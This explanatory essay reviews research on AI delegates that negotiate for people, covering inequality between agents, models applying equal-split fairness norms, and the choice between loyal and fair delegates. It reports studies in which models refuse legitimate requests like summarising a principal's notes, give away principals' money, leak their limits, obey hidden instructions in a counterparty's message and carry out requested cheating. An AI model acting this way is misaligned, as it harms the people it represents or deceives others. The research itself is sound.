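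When asked which they would use again, 44 per cent of participants chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, while 21 per cent wanted no AI. But groups with access to the delegate made the largest gains. Their total gain exceeded that of groups without AI by 8.4 per cent of the maximum possible, compared with 2.6 per cent for groups with the coach and 0.6 per cent for groups with the adviser.

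The result for the delegate is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to have AI or not. The estimate is probably somewhat too high as well. It implies that groups with the delegate reached about 62 per cent of the maximum, although people used it for only about half of their offers and simulated groups made up entirely of AI agents reached 59.5 per cent.

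Zhu and colleagues think the adviser and coach helped less because people changed or ignored good suggestions. People using the adviser changed 29 per cent of the offers they asked it for, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the AI took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond.

One concern about delegates is that they will exploit people who bargain for themselves. In games where a delegate was available, people who made all their own offers gained slightly more on average than people who used it, and 22 per cent more than people in groups without AI. This is mildly reassuring, but the 22 per cent difference could be due to chance, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that good bargainers were more likely to do without the delegate. Because everyone in a game could use the same delegate, the experiment doesn't show what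 happens when only some people have one.

The preference for the adviser also has more than one explanation. The researchers deliberately didn't tell people how good the AI was, so some may have chosen the adviser because they underestimated the delegate. Others said they wanted to stay in control. If they value control for its own sake, the adviser may have been the better choice for them even if it earned them fewer points.

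### Whether delegates will widen existing gaps

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three ways access to agents can be unequal. Some people have no agent, some have better agents than others, and some can run many at once. These advantages can add up, and even with identical agents, people who are better at using them may benefit more.

Sharp and colleagues describe pressures that could widen or narrow the gap between people with better and worse agents. Companies can charge more for agents that reason better or respond faster, and a firm with a sophisticated agent may outmanoeuvre a customer with a basic one. But agents are getting cheaper to run, and extra capability may add little for many tasks, so a cheap agent could be good enough. Governments or charities could also provide free agents that fill in forms and find benefits people are entitled to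 but haven't claimed.

Which of these arguments is stronger depends on the task. If a free agent completes Ana's benefit claim correctly, she gets the money even if someone else has a better agent. In bargaining, though, the result depends on how the two sides compare. In Project Deal, a stronger model got its principal a better price mainly when the other side had a weaker one. Cheap agents are therefore more likely to narrow gaps in access to services than gaps in bargaining.

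The comparison should also account for what people do without delegates. Rich people can already pay lawyers and brokers, and confident people already haggle. Someone who always pays the asking price might gain a lot from a mediocre agent, even if it usually loses to better ones.

None of these experiments shows whether richer people get better delegates. Anthropic assigned models at random, Zhu and colleagues gave everyone the same one, and Liang and Xu had no human principals. Sharp and colleagues argue that premium pricing could give richer people better delegates, but they don't measure whether it does.

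There are reasons to expect richer people to have better agents. Meta already lets paying subscribers have its agent make phone calls. In Anthropic's survey, 46 per cent said they would pay for an agent like theirs, which suggests that many others would use whatever was free. If a better agent costs $20 a month and saves $2.50 on each small deal, a user needs eight deals a month to break even. Someone who regularly buys or sells expensive things could recover the fee much sooner, and such people are likely to be richer.

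This pattern would change how we should judge the price effects in Project Deal. Suppose Ana, whose income is ten times Ben's, uses a stronger model to sell him something, and he pays $2.68 more as a result. Under the income weights described earlier, with an exponent of 1.4, his loss counts as much as a loss of about $67 would for her. If Ben were the seller and had the stronger model, Ana would pay him the extra $2.68, which would raise the weighted total.

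## Fairness norms that language models bring to delegated decisions

The gaps described so far came from differences in how well delegates bargained. A delegate can also leave its principal with less by following a fairness norm, such as equal shares, that nobody told it to apply.

### What counts as imposing a norm

Suppose someone gives Ana $100 and lets her decide how much to share with Ben. She tells her AI delegate to keep as much for her as it can, but it gives Ben $50. The delegate has imposed a norm on her by giving up money she could have had for a division she did not ask for. A delegate can also impose a norm by refusing an offer. If Ben makes Ana a final offer of $40 out of $100 and her delegate rejects it for being less than half, she loses $40 because of a standard she may not share.

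If Ana would have wanted an even split, the delegate is simply representing her. It may also give money away for reasons unrelated to fairness:

- Caution about rejection. The delegate offers more because the other side might refuse less, which would leave Ana with nothing.
- A habit of conceding. The delegate gives ground whatever the division already looks like.
- Poor bargaining. The delegate misses a better deal that was available.

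An older, broader concern is that a model will put its own values ahead of its principal's wishes. In *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told to rent a film for a customer who preferred Nazi propaganda to romantic comedies, and they consistently chose a comedy. The instructions also told the models to represent OpenAI, so the experiment's design created some of the conflict.

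Most experiments on fairness use one of two games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the dictator game, one player decides the split and the other must accept it.

An even offer in the ultimatum game can reflect either an equal-shares norm or caution about rejection. Suppose Ana's delegate is splitting $100 with Ben and expects him to always accept $50 but to accept $20 only half the time. Offering $50 leaves Ana with $50, while offering $20 leaves her with $80 half the time, or $40 on average. A delegate that pursues only Ana's money will therefore offer $50 rather than $20, as will one that follows an equal-shares norm. In the dictator game Ben can't refuse, so the delegate that pursues only Ana's money gives him nothing, while the one that follows the norm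 still gives him $50.

People also behave differently in the two games, giving more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) puts people's usual offers in the ultimatum game at 40 to 50 per cent. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which human dictators gave away about 28 per cent on average. Some of the apparent generosity in the ultimatum game is therefore probably caution about having an offer rejected.

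The dictator game doesn't rule out a habit of conceding, but the size of the gift is a clue. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt modelled people who dislike being ahead of others. If such a person keeps x dollars out of 100, the result is worth

x − β · (x − (100 − x))

to them, where β measures how much they dislike being ahead. Giving away a dollar costs them one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so they give if β is above one-half. They stop at $50, because giving more would cost money and open a gap in the other direction. A delegate that gives away $70 or $90 isn't following an equal-shares norm.

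### Playing for itself and advising a person

Araujo and Uhlig tested six language models as proposers in the ultimatum game, with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to divide. In half of the prompts, the model proposed a split between itself and another player, and in the other half it advised a person on how much to propose. The other player was either a person or another AI model. The researchers aimed for 50 responses to each version of the prompt.

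| Model (billions of parameters) | Average offer | Change when advising, against an AI | Change when advising, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (undisclosed) | 7.5% | −6 | −14 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 23.2% | +15 | −17 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (32) | 33.1% | −20 | −3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 44.1% | −91 | −55 |
| Mistral (7) | 62.3% | +9 | −5 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 67.9% | +11 | −20 |

The last two columns show how each model's offers changed, in percentage points, when it advised a person instead of playing for itself, adjusted by regression for the amount of money at stake. Across both kinds of opponent, the larger Llama model's offers fell by about 72 points, from roughly 92 per cent to 20 per cent when $10 was at stake. Gemma's overall change was only about 1 point, because its higher offers to AI players nearly cancelled out its lower offers to people. All six models offered human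 opponents less when advising someone.

When a model plays for itself, any gain it gives up is no loss to anyone, because the model can't spend the money. Prompts that set up this situation therefore can't show whether the model would impose a fairness norm on a principal. Using them to predict the model's advice can also be badly misleading, as the larger Llama's results show.

Most models' offers also changed with the size of the stakes. For each tenfold increase, the smaller Llama's offers fell by about 13 percentage points, the larger Llama's by 9, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's by 5. Gemma's rose by 6, and GPT-5 mini's barely changed. An equal-shares norm would give the same percentage at every level. Caution about rejection could explain the falls, because a small share is harder to turn down when the stakes are high. Someone who rejects 10 per cent of $10,000 gives up $1,000.

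The models' explanations also mostly concern rejection, and they often mention fairness as a way to get an offer accepted. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 out of $10 and give $9 to an AI model to make sure of getting something. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show what produced an offer, but avoiding rejection fits a $9 offer better than any ordinary idea of fairness does.

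Some caution may be sensible when an AI delegate deals with people. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, cite experiments in which people were more likely to reject a low offer from an AI system than from a person. In their own study, 1,153 people in Britain rated every way of dividing £10 in the dictator game. Participants rated offers as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf, although the most common ratings stayed the same.

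Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models missed out on a lot of money, but their measure combines two opposite mistakes, offering too much and offering too little. They assume that a person rejects anything below 25 per cent. GPT-5 mini lost about 92 per cent of the possible payoff because it usually advised offering people much less than that, which is poor bargaining rather than imposed fairness.

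All six models are more than a year old, and five were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tests twelve models as responders, and in some games they receive a guaranteed amount if they reject an offer. Only one model set its minimum acceptable offer at the level the payoffs implied. Another accepted 10 points in all 540 games when it could have had 40 by refusing. If a model's minimum matches the human one regardless of what rejection pays, the paper treats it as a memorised boundary. It could also be a firmly held norm, and the choices alone don't show which.

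### Giving when nobody can refuse

In the dictator game, Einwiller and colleagues found that most of the eight models they tested usually split the money equally. When models split it unequally, they tended to give away more than half, except for a small Qwen model that more often favoured itself. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, all far less capable than today's. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) also found that most models preferred equal splits. It fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the models' choices and estimated a stronger dislike of inequality than experiments usually find in people.

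Caution about rejection can't explain these gifts. But in Einwiller and colleagues' prompts, the model divided money between itself and another participant, so again no principal lost anything. When the money has no owner and the model has no goal, an even split may be the safest answer.

The results also depend on wording. Einwiller and colleagues tried eight system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Short prompts made little difference, but long ones that companies had written for their own chatbots sometimes made a big difference. DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini more generous, though Claude's did not. Gemini also gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Cook and colleagues got models to keep more by hiding the social context. A principal usually doesn't write the system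 prompt, or even see it, so a company's choice of wording could change how much of her money her delegate gives away.

More recent models show a similar default in a different game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite decide how much to pay into a common fund, and players risk losing their remaining money if the fund misses its target. Most models paid similar amounts whether the risk was low or high, and most paid in even when the risk was zero and the payments protected nobody. Deleting two phrases that hinted at equal shares did not reduce any model's contributions. Paying at zero risk looks more like a habit of contributing than a judgement about fairness, though for most models the zero-risk result depended on whether the prompt stated the goal clearly.

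Asking models to choose for themselves may soon stop working as a test. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which studies choices between gambles and certain payoffs, found that Claude Opus 5.5 often refuses such questions. It refused most often when choosing for itself, less often when a person would benefit (69 per cent of the time), and least often when choosing for another AI agent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 never refused.

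### Strict standards without generosity

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. Each question describes four people who have divided ten items that each of them values differently. The model answers as one of them whether its share is acceptable, or whether it would like to swap with someone.

Models and people agreed on which kinds of division were fairer, but the models applied stricter standards. In one comparison, every share either met the proportional standard, meaning it was worth at least a quarter of the total by the recipient's own values, or met a looser version of a fair-share standard. When shown only their own share, people accepted 80 per cent of the shares, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, accepted 33 per cent. When the questions also showed the other shares,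 people accepted 86 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted only 19 per cent, because the questions now included shares it would have preferred.

Some questions also showed how the others valued the shares, so respondents could tell who would gain from a swap. When a swap would benefit at least one side and harm neither, every model made such a swap more than 80 per cent of the time, while people did so less than half the time. Most models never made a swap at their own expense to help someone else, but a substantial fraction of people did. Three models were more willing than people to make swaps that helped only themselves.

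A delegate with such strict standards could hurt its principal by refusing an offer. Suppose the office can divide the ten hours only into a six-hour slot and a four-hour slot, and the computer stays locked unless both sides agree. Whoever gets four hours will envy the other, so no division that uses both slots is envy-free. If Ben's delegate rejects four hours for this reason, Ben gets nothing, though he would much rather have had the four hours. Han and colleagues warn of this kind of loss but didn't test it, because their models judged shares for themselves and had no principal.

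The fairness standard the models applied also depended on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, three models that showed their reasoning usually compared it with an equal fraction of the total or with the other shares. When asked about swapping shares, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A company that builds a delegate may therefore unintentionally set the delegate's fairness norm by how it phrases the request.

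### Dividing things between other people

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to act as an outside judge. This is not delegation, because the judge represents nobody, but it shows which divisions a model considers fair when it has nothing to gain. In one case, the models had to divide three items and 5 units of money:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
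|---|---|---|---|
| First person's value | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person's value | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person's value | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number, the values are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, but the third still envies the first, because the third values item 1 at 50. Giving the money to the third person removes all envy but leaves values of 45, 40 and 50.

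People chose the division worth 45 to everyone in 55 per cent of responses. GPT-4o chose it in 8 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did. Across all ten cases, the models often found divisions without envy, but rarely ones that made the recipients equally well off. In another case, where the recipients agreed on what each item was worth, every model except GPT-4o divided the money equally, even though those with less valuable items needed more of it to catch up.

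These choices may reflect limited skill more than principle. The models often gave each item to someone who valued it highly, and their explanations contained errors in simple comparisons. When the models could pick from a list, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose the division with equal values, while Gemini and Llama almost never did.

People's preference for 45 each also assumes that a point is worth the same to all three. Envy-freeness doesn't require that assumption, so someone who doubts that points can be compared between people could defend the models' preference for envy-free divisions. When the model was one of the recipients, it sometimes favoured itself and sometimes gave up value to the others.

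### Concessions and mistakes in bargaining

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* had 216 people play a chip-trading game like the one in *Choose Your Agent*, then had language models play it among themselves. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. People usually offered about one chip for each chip they wanted. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more, sometimes up to five, and proposed money-losing trades more often than people did. The paper suggests possible causes such as training on cooperative conversations or a learned dislike of unequal outcomes, but the experiment can't show which are responsible.

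An offer of five chips for one looks more like a concession than a fair trade, unless the five are worth very little. Even a one-for-one trade can benefit the two sides unequally. If a green chip is worth 50 cents to both sides, and a blue chip is worth 20 cents to the seller and 90 cents to the buyer, trading the blue chip for the green one gains the seller 30 cents and the buyer 40 cents.

The models' concessions didn't reduce the total gain. In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 per cent of the maximum gain and groups of people 59 per cent. When a model conceded, another copy of the same model benefited. If only Ana had such a delegate, its concessions would reduce her gain and increase Ben's.

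Newer models don't reliably divide gains equally. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that Claude's deals were often lopsided across 160 negotiation tasks. Only about 8 per cent of the deals by Claude and by GPT-5.4 were both efficient and roughly fair. In Project Deal, stronger models also got better prices for their principals, which they could not have done if both sides had insisted on dividing the gains equally.

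Agents sometimes split resources equally as a shortcut. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents share resources for projects with different needs. They asked for identical amounts in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended with a worse result than the agents could have reached. If both principals would have gained from an unequal split, the equal one is a failure to find out what each side needs, rather than a transfer from one principal to the other.

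Agents may know what the other side wants and still fail to use that information. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents with this knowledge often conceded without asking for enough in return. The final deals depended more on the opening offers than on what each side valued.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on delegates with clear instructions. Three copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group and were told to get it the best payoff. One copy proposed a plan, and all three had to approve it, or each group got a fallback payoff. Across 120 votes, the representatives approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone. Under each of the other 83 plans, one group would have lost points, and that group's representative rejected the plan.

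The representatives never sacrificed their group's points for the others, although the experiment didn't test whether they would give up part of a gain. Most of the lost value came from poor proposals. Two of the four possible plans in each game benefited everyone, so a random choice would have picked one about half the time. The proposer picked one in only 6 of 60 games, and in 31 of 60 when it could also see how many groups would gain from each plan.

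### How the results fit together

Two of the findings seem to conflict. Models gave away half their money in the dictator game, but Han and colleagues' models almost never helped someone at their own expense. A rule that everyone should get an equal share would explain both. A model following this rule would divide a windfall equally and reject a small share, but the rule would not require it to be generous once it had a fair share. However, the two studies mostly used different models and asked different questions, and in both studies the models' choices depended strongly on the question.

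Offers well above half don't fit this rule. In the ultimatum game, they are more likely to come from caution about rejection, and in the dictator game, from a habit of giving or a misreading of the task.

These experiments show that models often choose equal shares when nobody has told them whom to serve. The evidence that they do so against a principal's clear instructions is much weaker. A proper test would give a current model a principal's money, tell it to keep as much as possible, and make clear that the other person can't refuse. Researchers could then change which split leaves both people with the same amount, for example by changing how much each already has. If the model gave up money and the amount changed to match the new equal split, it would be imposing a norm. None of the experiments combines all of these conditions.

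### Losses through disclosure and pressure

Studies of loyalty have found that delegates can leave their principals much worse off in ways unrelated to fairness. In the earlier used-car sale, a delegate that insisted on splitting the gain equally would get the seller $1,000 more than her minimum. If the delegate instead revealed her minimum, the buyer could offer exactly that, and she would gain nothing.

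Liu measured this loss by adding to the opening messages of two language models a sentence revealing the principal's limit. When a negotiation ended in a deal both with and without this sentence, and the model had not revealed the limit on its own, the principal lost about 30 per cent of the available gain because of the sentence. The best of the 17 models obtained 32 per cent of the available gain on average, less than half as much as the simple rule-based agent.

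The most effective pressure was an instruction hidden in the other side's message, such as an order to accept or to reveal a passport number. It raised the share of negotiations in which the agent failed a duty to its principal by 16 percentage points. False deadlines and invented legal limits had no clear effect. The models tested were open models running with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

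Refusing too much can also be disloyal. Li and Shi tested whether 13 models revealed secrets, gave in to pressure or hinted that their principal was desperate, and whether they carried out the principal's ordinary requests. Nine models failed at most about 20 per cent of the tests. Three failed 54 to 75 per cent. These three seldom revealed anything and mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests, such as summarising the principal's own notes. Instructions and training that reduced one kind of failure tended to increase the other.

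### Equal money is not equal well-being

When a model does split money equally, the two people may gain very different amounts. In the $100 example, suppose Ana's income is ten times Ben's. Under the income weights described earlier, with an exponent of 1.4, giving each of them $50 raises Ben's well-being by about 25 times as much as Ana's.

| Aim | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | $50 | $50 |
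| Equal gains in well-being | $96 | $4 |
| Highest total gain | $0 | $100 |

To give both people the same gain in well-being, the delegates would have to give Ana $96, because she needs far more money than Ben to benefit as much. Few people would call that fair. The sum rule gives Ben everything, and so does the minimum rule if he is worse off than Ana overall. An equal split achieves none of these aims, and a model given only the $100 total can't calculate how far that split falls short of them.

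An imposed even split therefore costs Ben far more when his delegate gives away half the money than it costs Ana when hers does.

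## Whether a delegate should be fair or loyal

A delegate is loyal if it pursues only what its principal wants, and fair if it also gives weight to the other side's interests. A loyal delegate will offer an even split if its principal wants one, so loyalty need not be selfish. Loyal and fair delegates act differently when the principal wants more than a fair share or hasn't said what split they want. Suppose Ana is the seller in the earlier used-car example and has told her delegate only to sell the car. She would accept $12,000 and Ben would pay up to $14,000. A loyal delegate will push the price towards $14,000, while a fair one might settle near $13,000.

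### The case for loyalty

The argument for pushing towards $14,000 rests on four premises:

1. Ana chose her delegate and relies on it to act for her.
2. Ben has a delegate of his own.
3. Ana's delegate knows little about Ben's wealth or stakes, so it can't tell what would be fair to him.
4. The rules of the exchange can secure fairness better than either delegate can.

Under the *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US law, an agent must act loyally for the benefit of the principal (the person represented), follow lawful instructions and keep the principal's secrets. The agent can't also act for the other side unless the principal consents. But agents remain liable for their own wrongs, such as defrauding a buyer, even if the principal ordered them. The *Restatement* classes a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an agent,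 so these duties are a model for AI delegates but don't bind them directly.

Lawyers have more detailed rules for bargaining. Most US states base theirs on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which forbid lying to the other side about a material fact. A client's lowest acceptable price ordinarily isn't considered a material fact. Ana's lawyer could therefore tell Ben that Ana won't take less than $13,500 even if she would, but could not invent another buyer who has offered that much.

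Ana can't give her delegate more moral authority than she has. If it would be wrong for her to frighten Ben with an invented deadline, it is wrong for her delegate too. But it isn't wrong to ask $14,000 for a car, and a delegate that quietly gives up $1,000 of her money does something she never agreed to and may never discover. The fact that Ana chose the delegate is therefore a good reason for it not to be secretly generous. It is a weaker reason for any particular style of bargaining, because she may have chosen the product without knowing how it bargains.

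The premise that Ben has his own delegate matters most when he doesn't have one. The preamble to the Model Rules allows a lawyer to fight hard for a client and still assume that justice is being done, but only when the other side is well represented. Many people will not be well represented, because they will have weaker delegates, like the people who got worse prices in Project Deal, or no AI at all.

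A lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer must not pretend to be neutral. If that person's interests may conflict with the client's, the lawyer must not give them any legal advice except to get a lawyer. Ana's delegate could follow a similar rule by telling Ben whom it works for and suggesting that he get help. Ana loses little by this, but Ben may still pay $13,700 because he bargains badly.

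Lawyers who receive a document the other side plainly sent by mistake also have a duty to tell the sender. Liu found that language models often reveal their principals' limits, so a similar duty would matter for delegates. If Ben's delegate reveals that he would pay $14,000, Ana's could at least point out the slip. But Ana's delegate would still have the figure, and Ana could reasonably ask why she should give up an advantage that Ben's delegate gave her.

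Ignorance about Ben supports loyalty in some decisions more than in others. If Ana's delegate has no idea whether a dollar matters more to her or to him, it has no reason to think that charging him $100 more makes things worse overall. But suppose that threatening to walk away would gain Ana $100 on average and cost Ben $300, because some deals would collapse. To conclude that the threat would lower their total well-being, the delegate needs only to be confident that a dollar matters less than three times as much to Ana as to Ben. It also doesn't need to know anything about Ben's finances to avoid lying to him.

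The remaining premise is that rules secure fairness better than fair delegates do. Their main advantage is that they bind both sides, whereas a delegate that is fair on its own may hand money to one that isn't. People may exploit a fair delegate too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present, and could often exploit them. It also cites a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine instead of a person.

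A platform can ban invented offers, check deadlines or give everyone equal budgets. But when Ana's delegate phones a small shop or answers an advertisement by email, no platform sets the terms. Even when a platform does set them, its owner may write rules that favour its best customers. The premise holds for well-run exchanges, but elsewhere the prospect of better rules doesn't help Ben today.

### The case for fairness

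The argument for fairness is that delegates should give some weight to other people's interests even when their principals haven't asked them to. It has three premises: a developer's decision about how delegates bargain affects a huge number of deals, people may feel less responsible for what they delegate, and people without a delegate have no voice in what other people's delegates agree to.

A single tough seller affects only the people she meets. In Project Deal, sellers with the stronger model got an estimated $2.68 more per sale. If a company's delegates get the same extra amount, a million sales will move $2.68 million, much of it from people with weaker delegates. Those people's losses will recur instead of evening out, like the losses from poorly written instructions.

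However, if the company made every delegate insist on equal shares, it would also repeat any error in that norm a million times. That scale is a good reason for companies to choose defaults carefully and disclose them, but it doesn't show which default is right.

Using fair delegates might also change who wants them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models how moral AI can have this effect without changing anyone's mind in a given interaction. Moral AI changes which actions are available, which affects how others respond and who does well materially. Over time, that affects which preferences spread. For example, if people with fair delegates regularly lost money to people with loyal ones, those who cared about fairness would become worse off, and fewer people might want a fair delegate.

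The premise about voice concerns people outside the deal. Suppose Ana and Ben's colleague Dana also needs the shared computer but has no delegate, and she learns about the ten free hours only after Ana and Ben's delegates have divided them. Even if both delegates served their principals perfectly, Dana gets nothing. Ana's and Ben's consent can't justify this to her, because nobody asked for hers.

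A fair delegate might try to set aside an hour for Dana, but it would have to guess whether she wants one and whether Ana or Ben should give it up. A rule that reserves some hours for latecomers, or a delegate of her own, would serve her better. If she has neither, Ana's delegate could tell Ana that the deal affects someone who had no say. This is compatible with loyalty, since Ana may care about Dana and can't act on that concern unless she knows Dana is affected.

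### Whether people behave worse through a delegate

Earlier experiments found evidence that people use human agents to avoid responsibility. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) had people, called principals, either decide how much money to share with someone or hire an agent to decide. Principals tended to pick the agents who gave least, without having to tell them to give nothing, and recipients got less than when principals decided for themselves.

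Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether machines provide a similar escape. They showed 597 people ten die rolls on a screen and paid them one cent for each point reported, so a six was worth six cents whatever the die showed. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to instruct a simple program to do it:

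| How participants made their reports | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did. The less explicitly people had to ask for cheating, the more of them asked for it. The size of the dial's effect is uncertain because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been honest 14 per cent of the time. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, but random settings would have inflated the rolls too.

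Most AI delegates now take instructions in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions are less alarming. Another 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than human agents. In a version about declaring taxable income, with the tax going to the Red Cross, principals intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of earnings and human agents 85.0 per cent.

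The agents' behaviour differed much more than their instructions did. When principals asked for full cheating, human agents complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although refusing lost them money. Four language models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. A general reminder about fairness and integrity often failed to stop the models from cheating in the die task. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions.

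This weakens the comparison with agency law and the legal profession, which both developed around people who can refuse. A lawyer may withdraw if a client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. If an AI delegate has no such limit, making it loyal removes a check that human agents used to provide. However, the experiments concern lying for money, not taking a large share of a gain honestly, so they support building a delegate that won't cheat more clearly than they support building one that splits everything equally.

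Other experiments found that people behave better through machines. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch (2018) had people play bargaining games directly or through an agent they had programmed. People made fairer offers through the agents, even in a game where the proposer keeps the money if the other side refuses, so fear of rejection can't explain the result. People were also fairer when they had to decide in advance without an agent. The researchers argue that planning ahead leads people to consider the other side's position and rely on social norms.

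The work on the collective risk dilemma, the common-fund game described earlier, also reports that people behave more prosocially when they delegate to artificial agents. Contributing in this game can protect the contributor too, so the result is weaker evidence about fairness.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what people had to specify. In Hamman and colleagues' experiments, principals could hire someone and leave the decision to them, whereas De Melo and colleagues' participants had to set out what their agent would do. In the die task, the written rules required people to spell this out and the dial did not, although even the rules led to less honesty than reporting in person. An instruction such as "get me the best price" resembles the dial, because Ana can give it without deciding whether she wants her delegate to mislead Ben.

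### What people consider appropriate

Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States what others would find appropriate when a language model acts for someone. Participants rated each choice on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to numbers from −1 to 1. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the study measures perceived social norms more than private opinions.

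In the British experiment described earlier, people rated offers in the dictator game as less appropriate when a model made them. This held for eight of the eleven possible splits, including every split that favoured the model's principal. An equal split was still rated the most appropriate. Ratings fell by 0.21 for giving away £4 of £10 and by 0.20 for an equal split, so some of the disapproval seems to be about delegating the decision at all, not only about giving too little.

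In the American experiment, 1,505 people rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer in the ultimatum game. They rated rejection no less appropriate when a model rejected an offer on someone's behalf than when a person did. They also rated rejecting a low offer no more appropriate when a model had made it than when a person had. But when the offer gave the other side more than half, they rated rejection more appropriate if a model had made the offer, by 0.12 to 0.17. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people expect such models to be neither ungenerous nor too generous, since excessive generosity is unfair to the principal.

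This gives some support to a middle position, but it doesn't settle how Ana's delegate should sell a car. Both games divide money that neither player earned or had a special claim to. Participants knew only that a person had delegated the task, not what the person had asked for. The study measured what people in two Western countries think is appropriate, which may differ from what they would do or what is right.

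### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic takes a position close to the lawyer's in *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. The document distinguishes the people Claude acts for from those whose interests it should merely take into account. In a negotiation, Anthropic asks Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but "without representing their interests". The document also covers the case where the other side's agent is another copy of Claude. The chapter *Avoiding harm* compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others.

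OpenAI's guidance likewise starts from the user's wishes. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asked models to consider the likely preferences of third parties, among others, when interpreting instructions, and to assume that users weakly prefer kindness unless there was evidence to the contrary. That would leave a delegate some room to be considerate if Ana said only "sell my car". But explicit instructions overrode the assumption, and models were not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality".

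OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage warning that a model risks "paternalism or worse" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. A delegate that gave Ben a discount because it was sure Ana would approve on reflection would be doing roughly that.

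The revision also adds a principle about following relevant social norms, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The answer for Ana's delegate then depends on which norm is relevant. People who divide a windfall usually expect equal shares, while people who buy used cars expect the seller to ask for more than she would accept. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

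### Designs between the two

One option is an honest but partisan delegate, which never lies but otherwise bargains for the best deal it can get for Ana. It could be stricter than a lawyer and refuse to misstate her minimum. It would then have to decline every question about that minimum, because if it answered only when the truth helped her, Ben's delegate could infer the other answers from its silence. Ana's delegate needs to know her preferences, her minimum and what it may disclose, but nothing about Ben. Its honesty protects him from deception, but not from being outbargained by a more skilful delegate.

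Another option is to let Ana choose how fair her delegate should be. An obvious version has the delegate maximise

Ana's gain + w · Ben's gain,

where she sets w. This does less than it seems to. Each extra dollar on the price adds 1 to the total and takes away w, so for any w below 1 the delegate still pushes the price as high as possible. The setting does affect wasteful tactics. With w above one-third, the delegate would reject the threat that gains Ana $100 and costs Ben $300.

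Ana could instead tell her delegate to take no more than 60 per cent of the joint gain, which would cap the price at $13,200. But to apply this limit, her delegate would have to know that Ben would pay $14,000, which his delegate has good reason to hide. A limit based on the usual price for similar cars avoids this problem because her delegate can look that price up. She might also want her delegate to be fair only to those who are fair in return, so that others can't exploit it.

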